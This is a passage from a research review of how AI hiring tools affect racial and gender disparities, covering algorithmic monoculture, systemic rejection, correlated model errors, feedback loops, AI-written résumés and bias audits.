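The two-stage model's arithmetic applies to any two groups, but managers may treat race and gender differently. In a draft paper, *Does Information on Past Choices Affect Diversity in Hiring and Promotions?*, Flory, Leibbrandt and Stoddard studied more than 5,000 applicants to a technology division of a Fortune 100 company. Under the usual hiring process, non-White interviewees were up to 21% less likely than White interviewees to get an offer, while women were 12% to 14% more likely than men. A balanced shortlist at this company might therefore work well for women and poorly for non-White applicants, though differences in interview performance could explain some of the racial gap.

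Changing how managers decide can also help. When Flory and colleagues showed managers the race and gender mix of their own and their peers' past hires, non-White candidates' chance of an offer rose by 2.3 percentage points. Women's chance fell by 2.4 points, though the evidence for this drop is weaker. The Equality Action Center (2025) reports that the disadvantage men of colour faced at the offer stage shrank from 13 points to 6 after an employer adopted practices such as holding every group to the same standards.

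Parasurama and Ipeirotis's main model also assumes that both groups are equally qualified on average. If one group has lower average scores, a balanced shortlist does even less to diversify hires. This could matter for Black applicants where unequal schooling or past discrimination has left them with weaker résumés.

Many shortlist rules for race also require much less than half the places to go to minority candidates. The National Football League's Rooney Rule requires teams to interview at least one ethnic minority candidate for a head coaching job. Suppose 10 of 100 equally qualified applicants are Black and an employer shortlists ten people. About a third of such lists would contain no Black candidate, so a rule requiring at least one would raise the average number of Black candidates on a list from 1 to about 1.33. Even if the manager's criteria were unrelated to the algorithm's, the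 chance of hiring a Black candidate would rise only from 10% to about 13%.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis say that employers apply diversity rules to the shortlist because US law bars hiring quotas. But setting a lower cut-off for one group may still conflict with the legal ban on adjusting scores by group, which Rottman and colleagues describe. In the simulation, men would become finalists at about 0.65 times the rate of women, which fails the four-fifths rule.

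Attracting more applicants from an underrepresented group avoids the need for separate cut-offs. In the example with 20 women and 80 men, adding 20 equally qualified women would raise the chance of a female hire from 20% to 33%, even if the manager and the algorithm agreed completely.

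## What happens when many employers use the same vendor's tool?

When employers use the same vendor's screening tool, some people fail the screening everywhere they apply, more often than chance would predict. In the largest study of one vendor's recommendations, about a tenth of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, even though the vendor's overall figures passed the four-fifths rule. It is less clear whether sharing a vendor caused either result or leaves more people out of work.

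Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many employers screen applicants with the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field has the same crop.

### Four million applications through one vendor

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Most of the jobs were white-collar, and about half of the employers had revenues above $5 billion. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

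Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. The score depends only on how they play, so a name or a résumé can't affect it directly.

For each client, pymetrics used game play to train a model to tell at least 50 of the employer's current staff in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then scored each new applicant from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those who played more like the staff. Scores above 0.5 became "recommend" and scores below 0.5 became "do not recommend". On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants.

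A model trained this way learns what the people who now hold the job are like, and they aren't necessarily the people who do it well. It can also reproduce a racial imbalance among the staff if racial groups play the games slightly differently. The company tried to remove such gaps from each model before using it.

Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection, which is reasonable for positions that attract 2,400 applications on average, since nobody can read them all. But the records don't show what employers did with the recommendations, and some employers saw three or five tiers instead of a yes or no. The racial gaps in interviews could therefore be smaller or larger than the gaps in recommendations.

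### How the overall figures hid the problem

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Earlier research by pymetrics staff had also found no gap large enough to fail the rule.

US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, however, and an average over many jobs can hide large gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, and equally many applications to each job, it might look like this:

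| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate / White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60% | 70% | 1.17 |
| Finance | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Both together | 55% | 50% | 0.91 |

When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%) had adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's summary incorrectly describes the 26% as a share of applicants.) For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions had adverse impact, and those positions received 14.7% of their applications.

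The share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants is 10.6% after correcting for testing so many positions, and would have been 17.6% without the correction. The correction method is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags, or about four of the 82. The same method flagged only 0.8% of positions for Hispanic applicants and 0.5% for White applicants, which also suggests that chance isn't the main explanation.

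If the models had recommended Black applicants for those 82 positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. That is 29% of the applications Black applicants sent to those positions and 7.5% of all the applications they sent.

Only about 40% of applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the number of people affected, since they had to leave out positions where too few applicants gave this information. But the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who withhold their race score differently from those who report it. Also, of the applicants who gave a country, only about 35% were in the United States.

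### Results by occupation

The table shows the share of positions with adverse impact in each occupational group, after the correction for chance. The average impact ratio compares Black applicants with the most selected group.

| Occupational group | Positions tested for Black applicants | Average impact ratio, Black | Adverse impact, Black | Adverse impact, Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 14.7% | 0% |
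| Business and finance | 115 | 0.83 | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Computer and mathematical | 48 | 0.81 | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.65 | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Legal | 11 | 0.82 | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 0.83 | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| Other occupations | 26 | 0.84 | 0% | 3.6% |
| No occupation recorded | 425 | 0.84 | 10.4% | 4.9% |

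Adverse impact against Black applicants was more common in the better-paid occupational groups. It appeared in 33 of the 216 management, business, computing, engineering and legal positions (15%), but in 5 of the 105 sales and office positions (5%). A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.006 for this difference. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because some positions share a model or an employer and so aren't independent.

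If the pattern is real, it would reinforce the shortage of Black workers in management and computing. A model that learns from current staff may be more likely to mark down Black applicants in occupations with few Black staff, which could explain the pattern. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The table shows little about low-paid manual work. Jobs for warehouse labourers and material movers received 13% of all applications, but the table groups them among the 26 positions in "other occupations". More than half of the positions have no recorded occupation.

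These results also do not show that sharing a vendor caused the gaps. The study has no comparable records from other vendors, and most positions had no adverse impact in the strict sense. The vendor's models varied quite a bit in whether they had adverse impact, even though they all relied on much the same games.

### Rejection from every position

Systemic rejection means that an applicant is turned down for every position they applied to. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% got no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

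Some people would be this unlucky even if every decision were independent. If *s*₁ is the selection rate of the first position, *s*₂ that of the second, and so on, then:

chance of systemic rejection = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

If decisions were independent and every position had the average selection rate of 58.2%, an applicant to four positions would have about a 3% chance (0.418⁴) of being rejected from all of them. For ten positions, the chance would be less than 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated this baseline using each position's actual selection rate and found that systemic rejection was more common than the baseline at every number of applications.

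The figure for ten positions is based on only the 522 applicants who applied to exactly ten, so 4% is about 21 people. The figure for four positions is much more reliable because it covers 35,712 applicants. But 84% of applicants applied to just one position through pymetrics, and the study has no data on the applications they made elsewhere.

In a few cases, applicants were rejected repeatedly because employers used the same model. Employers shared 42 of the models, so someone who applied to two companies could get the same score at both. More often, the models differed but used the same game results. The vendor stored each person's results and reused them for up to 330 days, so someone who played badly because of a headache could have those results used in every application that relied on them for most of a year.

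For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at data from Kline, Rose and Walters's correspondence study of large US firms. They treated fictitious applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one applicant. The rate of systemic rejection was close to what independent decisions would predict. Among applicants with 20 applications, for example, 0.5% got no callback, compared with a predicted 0.4%. Across all numbers of applications, the difference from the predicted rate wasn't significant (p = 0.69).

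This contrast is weaker evidence against shared vendors than it seems. The fictitious applicants were equally qualified by design, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in their qualifications, and careful recruiters working independently would still tend to reject the same weak ones. Suppose half of all applicants have a 17% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half have a 67% chance. The average rejection rate is 42%, as at pymetrics, and about 10% of those who apply to four employers will be rejected by all of them, even with no shared software.

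The excess over chance could come from shared software, real differences between applicants, or both. The study has no measure of job performance, which would help separate these causes by showing whether the people every model rejected could have done the work.

Bommasani and colleagues also don't give systemic rejection rates by race, but repeated applications can magnify a racial gap. If decisions were independent and made at the overall selection rates, about 5.1% of Black applicants and 3.0% of White applicants to four positions would be rejected from all four. The Black rejection rate is 1.14 times the White rate for a single position and 1.7 times for all four.

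### How widely applicants would need to apply

Because an algorithm gives the same result each time, researchers can find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues had 495 pymetrics models score 939 randomly chosen applicants. Even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of the models.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they listed the models that had assessed that person, then added every model that shared at least one applicant with these. The average list grew from 1.23 models to 145. They then drew models at random from each list, as if the person had applied for one position for each model drawn.

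Applicants had to submit 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. Getting an interview would take more applications, because a recommendation only gets an applicant as far as a human recruiter.

### Would different vendors reject different people?

The pymetrics models predate the spread of language models in hiring, and scoring games is quite different from reading résumés. But language models from different companies also tend to make similar decisions.

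Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They treated human ratings of some résumé-job pairs as correct and measured how far each model's ratings differed from them. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was only slightly higher for models from the same company, and more accurate models made more similar errors.

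They then simulated a market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because all the firms would interview the same quarter.

Switching vendors would therefore help applicants a good deal compared with a single shared model, but much less than independent decisions would. Some of the agreement between models may be harmless. Human ratings of résumés are subjective, so when models agree with each other but not with the human rating, the models may sometimes be right.

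Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (*Monocultural Biases*, 2026) tested ten newer models on jobs in 76 occupations that usually require a degree. Each model chose repeatedly between two candidates, one of whom had a name and graduation date that signalled race, gender and age. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If each model's preference were decided by a coin toss, this would happen about 1% of the time.

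When models had only pre-training, 5.6% of candidates were excluded. This rose to 17.3% after the later stages of training, which include alignment. Most of the increase came from the models' assessments of qualifications becoming more similar, which employers would want.

Exclusion rates for the demographic groups ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% and differed mainly by age, averaging 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Most models slightly favored Black candidates. These results suggest that widespread use of language models wouldn't exclude Black applicants as a group but could make age discrimination more uniform across employers. However, the candidate profiles were short lists of job titles, degrees and skills, and full résumés might give different results.

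### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Monoculture can also harm employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that two firms can each have good reason to replace their own recruiters with a more accurate algorithm, whatever the other firm does, even though both would hire better people on average if they kept their recruiters.

Suppose three people, one of them outstanding, apply to two firms that hire one person each, in random order. A recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and last 25% of the time. The algorithm ranks that applicant slightly better, at 56%, 22% and 22%. These numbers are invented for illustration. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

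| Who ranks the applicants | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own recruiter | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Algorithm at A, recruiter at B | 44.8% | 38.8% |
| Same algorithm at both | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Firm A gains by adopting the algorithm, and Firm B then does slightly better by adopting it too. But once both use it, the chance that at least one of them hires the outstanding applicant has fallen from 81% to 78%. When they share a ranking, the firm that hires second takes the next name on the list. Both firms therefore miss anyone the algorithm puts last, whereas a separate recruiter would give that person another chance.

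The loss in this example is small, and later work suggests it usually would be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit on how much value a hiring market can lose this way and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models.

### Is systemic rejection unfair?

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that widespread use of the same hiring tool can wrong applicants even when it doesn't disadvantage a protected group. In their view, an employer that interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but usually doesn't wrong the people it ignores, since they can apply elsewhere. If every employer adopts that rule, the same people lose access to a large part of working life, which requires a justification that an arbitrary rule lacks.

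One proposed remedy is to add some randomness. Suppose ten people in a pool are well qualified, and two equally accurate algorithms each find nine of them but miss a different person. If every employer uses the same algorithm, the same qualified person is overlooked every time. Choosing between the two algorithms at random for each decision would give both people a chance without reducing accuracy, but this only helps if equally accurate algorithms select different people.

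Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that systemic exclusion is a weaker objection than it seems. Their main argument is that the number of jobs limits how many people can be hired. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Even when firms do share one, rejection by the first doesn't guarantee rejection by the next, because once the top-ranked candidate takes a job, the runner-up moves to the top of the list.

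Hedden and Raghavan's argument is a good answer to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment. The high exclusion rates in Kim and colleagues' simulation depend on every firm interviewing a fixed share of applicants, however many other firms want the same people. In practice, firms that lose their first choice often go further down the list. But Hedden and Raghavan assume that employers fill the same number of jobs whether or not they share a tool. If employers who share a tool all pursue the same few people, some searches may fail or take longer, and an applicant who is screened out everywhere may spend months unemployed before any employer reaches their name.

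Another worry is that the same people would lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm should respond to new qualifications and recent work. The pymetrics system responded more slowly because it reused game results for up to 330 days.

They take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm may keep choosing familiar kinds of candidates and never learn that others are just as good. In their simulations, firms with separate information found the best candidates more reliably than firms that shared one source. An algorithm that pooled all the firms' information did better at hiring than either, but it might be too costly for employers to build.

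Monoculture can help some applicants. In the market model in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), everyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm, so they can all take the job they like best. Monoculture also makes extra applications matter less. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to find a job if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if all firms used the same model.

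Extra applications are much less useful if they all go to the same algorithm. This would reduce the advantage of people with the time and money to apply widely, but it would also weaken one of the ways Black applicants can make up for lower callback rates.

Peng and Garg say that their results don't address whether monoculture spreads racial bias. Even if the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture can change who is left without one. Suppose 60 White and 60 Black applicants, all equally able, compete for 100 jobs, ten at each of ten firms. The table shows average results. In its first row, two firms choose first and hire only White applicants, and the other eight then choose fairly.

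| Hiring at the ten firms | White applicants without a job | Black applicants without a job |
|---|---|---|
| Two hire only White applicants, eight are fair | 8 | 12 |
| All use a tool that ranks White applicants first | 0 | 20 |
| All use a fair tool | 10 | 10 |

Twenty people are left without a job in every case, as Hedden and Raghavan's argument implies, but the racial gap ranges from zero to a third of all Black applicants. When only a few employers discriminate, Black applicants can still find work elsewhere, which they can't do if every employer uses the same biased tool. A fair tool would remove the bias everywhere at once. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and correct in one shared algorithm than in many separate ones, although at pymetrics researchers found it only when they tested each position separately.

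## Could small biases add up to larger gaps between occupations?

They could, but no study has measured how AI hiring tools affect employment by race or occupation. The existing evidence is arithmetic, economic models and data on parts of the hiring process. It gives reasons to expect small biases to build up, and some reasons to expect the labour market to offset them.

### Small gaps at several stages

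An employer that draws up a shortlist, interviews and then hires makes three selections. The overall impact ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage, so a ratio of 0.9 at every stage gives an overall ratio of about 0.73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

| Stage | White applicants left | Black applicants left | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | – |
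| Shortlist | 400 | 360 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Interview passed | 200 | 162 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Hired | 100 | 73 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The process as a whole fails the four-fifths rule even though each stage passes it. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) derives a similar result for a measure that compares only qualified applicants, but that result requires extra assumptions.

US guidelines partly allow for this. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rules (EEOC, 2000), an employer first checks the total selection process for a job, then examines the separate stages if the total shows adverse impact. An audit of the screening tool alone would find only the first 0.9.

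Later stages of hiring don't necessarily repeat the gap. If a tool holds Black applicants to a higher standard, those it passes will be stronger on average than the White applicants it passes. A fair interviewer should then pass the Black applicants at a higher rate, which would partly close the gap.

### Similar hiring rates, different jobs

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed candidates through several stages at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Its staff search a commercial platform for candidates and send shortlists to employers. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022. It has no data on race, so most of the evidence here is about gender.

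Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so their hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The shortlists looked quite different when the audit separated vacancies by pay and hours.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
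| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Shortlisting also made some fields more segregated. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, where women were already 70.7% of matched candidates, their share was 4.9 percentage points higher among those shortlisted.

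The audit can't show whether the platform, the staff or the mix of candidates caused these gaps, and it has no data on qualifications or experience. The agency doesn't systematically collect results from employers, so the hiring figures are less reliable than the shortlisting ones.

Gaps by country of origin widened between shortlisting and forwarding to employers. Candidates from other EU countries reached shortlists at 0.57 times the Spanish rate, and the agency forwarded them to employers at 0.39 times. For non-EU candidates the ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.15, but the second figure looks unreliable. The audit reports 242 people in this group, so a forwarding rate of 0.077% would be less than one person. Gaps between age groups, however, were smaller among people hired than among those shortlisted.

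A hiring gap can leave Black and White workers unevenly spread across occupations without leaving anyone unemployed. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White workers compete for 100 well-paid jobs, and whoever misses out takes one of 100 badly paid jobs. If employers hire Black applicants for the well-paid jobs at 0.73 times the White rate, about 42 Black and 58 White workers get them. Black workers then hold about 58% of the badly paid jobs.

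### Tools that learn from past hires

An employer learns how well people perform only by hiring them. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models this problem. In the model, firms have too little data on minority workers to estimate their skill accurately, so they tend to hire majority workers. The data on minority workers therefore stay scarce, and these workers can remain underrated indefinitely.

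Bad luck is enough to start this. If 70% of recruits succeed in a job, whatever their race, and an employer has records of 50 White recruits but only three Black ones, there is a 22% chance that at most one of those three succeeded. A tool that learned from these records could conclude that Black applicants, or people with similar résumés, succeed at most a third of the time. It would then stop recommending them, so the employer would never see evidence that the tool was wrong. If the first three Black recruits had all succeeded, the employer would hire more and soon learn the true rate.

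This risk is greatest in occupations with few Black workers, such as flying aircraft, and small in bus driving, where employers have plenty of data. An algorithm that gives unfamiliar candidates a bonus, like the one Li and colleagues simulated, could reduce the risk. So could a temporary rule favouring minority candidates until employers have learned enough, which the 2020 model supports.

Human preferences can produce a similar loop. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) models hiring by people who favour candidates like themselves, so each recruit affects who is hired next. The model assumes that some groups actually perform better than others and that the hiring committee grows indefinitely. Real committees have limited places, so the influence of early hires would probably fade faster.

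A third kind of loop changes who applies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns that repeated decisions against a group could make it disappear from the candidate pool. There is some evidence that AI use can deter applicants. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower among those who learned that AI would do the matching. But in the experiment by Avery and colleagues, telling applicants that AI would score their interviews made little difference. Neither experiment shows that Black applicants withdraw more than others.

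These loops can preserve a gap without widening it. A tool that copies a ratio of 0.9 from past hires keeps it at 0.9. The ratio falls to 0.81 and then 0.73 only if each new version of the tool reduces it by another 10%. In Barcelona, the gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates halved over the same period, which by itself would halve a gap measured in points, but this gap shrank by four-fifths.

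### Expecting rejection

Discrimination can also change what applicants do years before they apply. The best-known model of this is Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), which *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (2018) cites. Its central idea is that a worker pays for training only if:

cost of training < value of the job × (chance of getting it with training − chance without)

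If employers distrust a whole group, training does less to improve its members' chances, so fewer of them train, which makes the employers' distrust accurate.

In an invented version, the employer can't observe training, only a test result. Of the trained applicants, 30% clearly pass and 70% get an unclear result. Of the untrained, 40% get an unclear result and 60% fail. Training costs are spread evenly between zero and the full value of the job. The employer accepts a group's applicants with unclear results only if more than half of those applicants are trained.

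| | Employer accepts unclear results | Employer rejects unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 30% |
| Chance of the job without training | 40% | 0% |
| Share of the group that trains | 60% | 30% |
| Trained people among the unclear results | 72% | 43% |

Both columns are stable. Two groups with the same abilities could end up in different columns, and the employer would be right about each group. Better prediction wouldn't help, since an accurate algorithm would rate applicants with unclear results as riskier if they came from the distrusted group.

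A tool that couldn't distinguish the groups might help. If the groups were the same size, 59% of all the people with unclear results would be trained, so the employer would accept unclear results from everyone. Members of the distrusted group would then have as much reason to train as anyone else. For this to work, the tool would have to ignore race and every proxy for it, and workers would have to notice the change.

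*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) summarises a related model in which discrimination lowers minorities' incentive to build skills, even though the groups start with the same average skills. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2017) applies this reasoning to hiring rules and argues that checking whether an algorithm treats equally qualified applicants alike is too narrow, because hiring also gives people a reason to gain qualifications.

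The right remedy depends on which problem an employer has. Temporary preferences work well when the employer lacks data, but they can backfire in Coate and Loury's setting. If the employer in the example had to hire everyone from the distrusted group, training would no longer improve that group's chances, and none of its members would pay for it.

These models assume that workers know how employers treat their group and can afford to train. Workers may plausibly know about a well-publicised barrier to a profession, but they are less likely to know about bias in a résumé ranking they never see. The models also don't measure whether any AI hiring tool has changed anyone's decision to train.

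### Résumés written by AI

Applicants respond much faster by changing how they apply. Many now use language models to write their résumés, and the employer's model may prefer those résumés.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had language models rewrite only the opening summary of each résumé, using the facts in the rest of it. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the one it judged stronger.

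After controlling for writing quality, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This is the probability of choosing the model's own summary minus the probability of choosing the human-written one, so a model at 82% chose its own about 91% of the time. The models also chose their own summaries when human judges preferred the human-written ones, but Xu and colleagues used only 30 pairs for each comparison in the earlier version of their paper.

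The researchers then simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each simulation included two résumés from each of five people, one with a human-written summary and one with an AI-written summary, and the model picked four of the ten. The paper describes the résumés with AI-written summaries as 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. A chart in the earlier version suggests that these figures are differences between the two groups' shares of shortlist places. If so, a figure of 60% means that résumés with AI-written summaries took 80% of the places and were four times as likely to be shortlisted as the others. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the car trade.

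Applicants who use AI gain an advantage over those who write for themselves. Using the same model as the employer matters less. Models' preferences between their own summaries and another model's were weaker and less consistent, and GPT-4o even favored DeepSeek-V3's writing over its own.

Xu and colleagues didn't study race, but unequal AI use could affect racial disparities. If, hypothetically, 70% of White applicants and 60% of equally qualified Black applicants used AI, the impact ratio would be about 0.90 with a fourfold advantage for AI users and 0.96 with the smallest advantage in the simulation. If Black applicants used AI more than White applicants did, they would be selected at a higher rate. Instructing the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or having three models vote, cut the preference by 17% to 63%. The models tested are now old, so the size of the preference today is uncertain.

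Commercial products may reward AI writing too. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, for its report *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026). Both scored ChatGPT's CVs higher than human-written ones, even though ChatGPT's had unfilled placeholders, such as one for the applicant's degree.

Scores also varied for no visible reason. Manatal gave the same ChatGPT CV 55% on one submission and 78% on another. On Talenteria, the same scripted interview answers scored between 4.9 and 6.0 out of 10. Random variation like this helps weak applicants near a cut-off at the expense of strong ones, but it doesn't favour any race.

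The test was small. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), two staff members applied for two kinds of job using free trials. They wrote minimal CVs themselves but gave ChatGPT the whole job advert, so the platforms may have rewarded the advert's wording rather than AI writing. Talenteria (2026) replied that it doesn't intentionally favour AI-written CVs.

### When a good application stops meaning much

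If everyone can produce a polished application, employers learn less from reading one. Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this in *Making Talk Cheap*, using data on coders on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before language models, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a coder's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted who would complete the work. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted who would complete the work.

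Galdin and Silbert then used data from before language models to simulate a market in which written proposals carried no information at all.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Jobs that led to a hire | −1.5% |

In the simulation, able workers lose and less able ones gain. This is an extreme case, because the simulation removes the signal completely and leaves out other effects of AI, such as making coders more productive. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* finds that the effect on screening depends on who benefits most from AI. If experts do, applications become more informative. But *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) finds that AI helped less skilled writers more, which narrowed differences between cover letters.

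None of these studies reports results by race. The risk for Black applicants is that employers who can't judge individuals will rely more on what they believe about groups. A standard way to write this is:

estimate = *s* × applicant's own signal + (1 − *s*) × assumed group average

Take two applicants whose applications both deserve a 70, and an employer who assumes that White applicants average 50 and Black applicants 46. If applications are fairly informative and *s* is 0.5, the estimates are 60 and 58. If *s* falls to 0.1, they are 52.0 and 48.4, so the gap nearly doubles without any change in the employer's beliefs. (These numbers are invented.)

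Employers may look for evidence that is harder to fake. *Signaling in the Age of AI* suggests that this could favour established workers over newcomers, which would make it harder to enter a better-paid occupation. AI interviews might have the opposite effect. Aka and colleagues found that 21% of the applicants who completed one had listed a required skill on their résumé that they couldn't demonstrate. The interview reports also helped predict who would pass the final interview, and they helped more for junior jobs than for others. But applicants spent about 53 hours in interviews for every hour that recruiters saved.

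### Choosing who conducts the interview

Some employers let applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer, and that choice can become evidence. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a study by Jabarian and Reshidi, who used data from Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with AI interviewers. Nearly 80% of applicants given the choice picked the AI, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*.

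Jabarian and Reshidi fitted a model of how applicants choose and compared three situations:

- **Employers ignore the choice.** Applicants pick the interviewer who suits them, more of them get jobs, and employers end up with more poor matches.
- **Employers use the choice, but applicants don't know.** Employers and strong applicants gain, while weak applicants lose.
- **Everyone knows that the choice counts.** Employers and strong applicants gain slightly, and weak applicants remain worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

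The summary gives no results by race. Black applicants might choose the AI for a different reason, such as expecting a human interviewer to be prejudiced. If so, an employer who has learned to read that choice as a sign of weakness would mark them down for trying to avoid discrimination.

### Forces that could shrink the gaps

Applicants rejected by one employer can often find work with another. Aka and colleagues looked up applicants on LinkedIn after five months. Of those who failed the AI interview, 21% reported a new job, compared with 23% of those who passed and 16% of those who never completed it. Failing therefore did little to keep people out of work. The rate was 41% for applicants whom recruiters shortlisted, though some of them may have got the advertised job.

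This is more reassuring about unemployment than about occupations, because the data don't show whether the new jobs were as good. Applying elsewhere also helps less if employers share a vendor, because some applicants then fail the screening everywhere they apply, as Bommasani and colleagues found.

Competition might also hurt biased employers, though there are reasons to doubt that it does so quickly. A firm that turns away good Black applicants has to settle for weaker workers or pay more, while its rivals can hire the people it rejected. But in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers hired less able workers and were no worse off, because wages fell too. Rivals also can't profit from a tool's mistakes if they all use that tool. And Wang and colleagues note that the callback gap has not noticeably improved over the decades, as it should have if competition reliably removed discrimination.

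The most promising offsetting force is that a bias at one stage of hiring can cancel an opposite bias at another. A process that combined the slight preference for Black candidates in Wang and colleagues' aligned models (a ratio of 1.09) with the callback gap at large US firms (0.92) would have an overall ratio of about 1.00. If such tools spread in management and computing, more Black workers could enter those fields, and employers would gain the data they now lack. But people at later stages can undo a tool's choices, and the older game-based tools that Bommasani and colleagues studied had adverse impact most often in well-paid fields.

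### From new hires to the whole workforce

If Black workers made up 12.6% of applicants for management jobs, the same as their share of all jobs, and passed each of three stages at 0.9 times the rate of other applicants, they would get about 9.5% of the posts. They now hold 9.1%. Repeated small biases could therefore produce most of the present gap. The calculation doesn't show that they did, because schooling, experience and promotion also affect who becomes a manager.

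Changes in hiring would take years to show up in employment figures. If a tenth of management jobs changed hands each year and a new tool removed the entire hiring gap, the Black share of managers would rise by about a third of a percentage point in the first year and reach only 10.5% after five. A tool that created a gap would change the share just as slowly. To detect either effect, researchers would need to follow applicants of each race into their later jobs, and compare employers that adopted a tool with similar employers that didn't.

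## Do bias audits and required human oversight reduce disparities?

It is unclear whether bias audits and required human oversight reduce disparities. New York City has required bias audits since July 2023, but few employers have published one, and the main official review examined enforcement rather than hiring. The EU has postponed its human oversight rules for hiring tools from August 2026 to December 2027.

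A bias audit compares how often applicants from each group pass the AI screening, so it can reveal a pattern across thousands of applications. Human oversight depends on a person noticing and correcting mistakes about individual applicants.

### New York City's audit law

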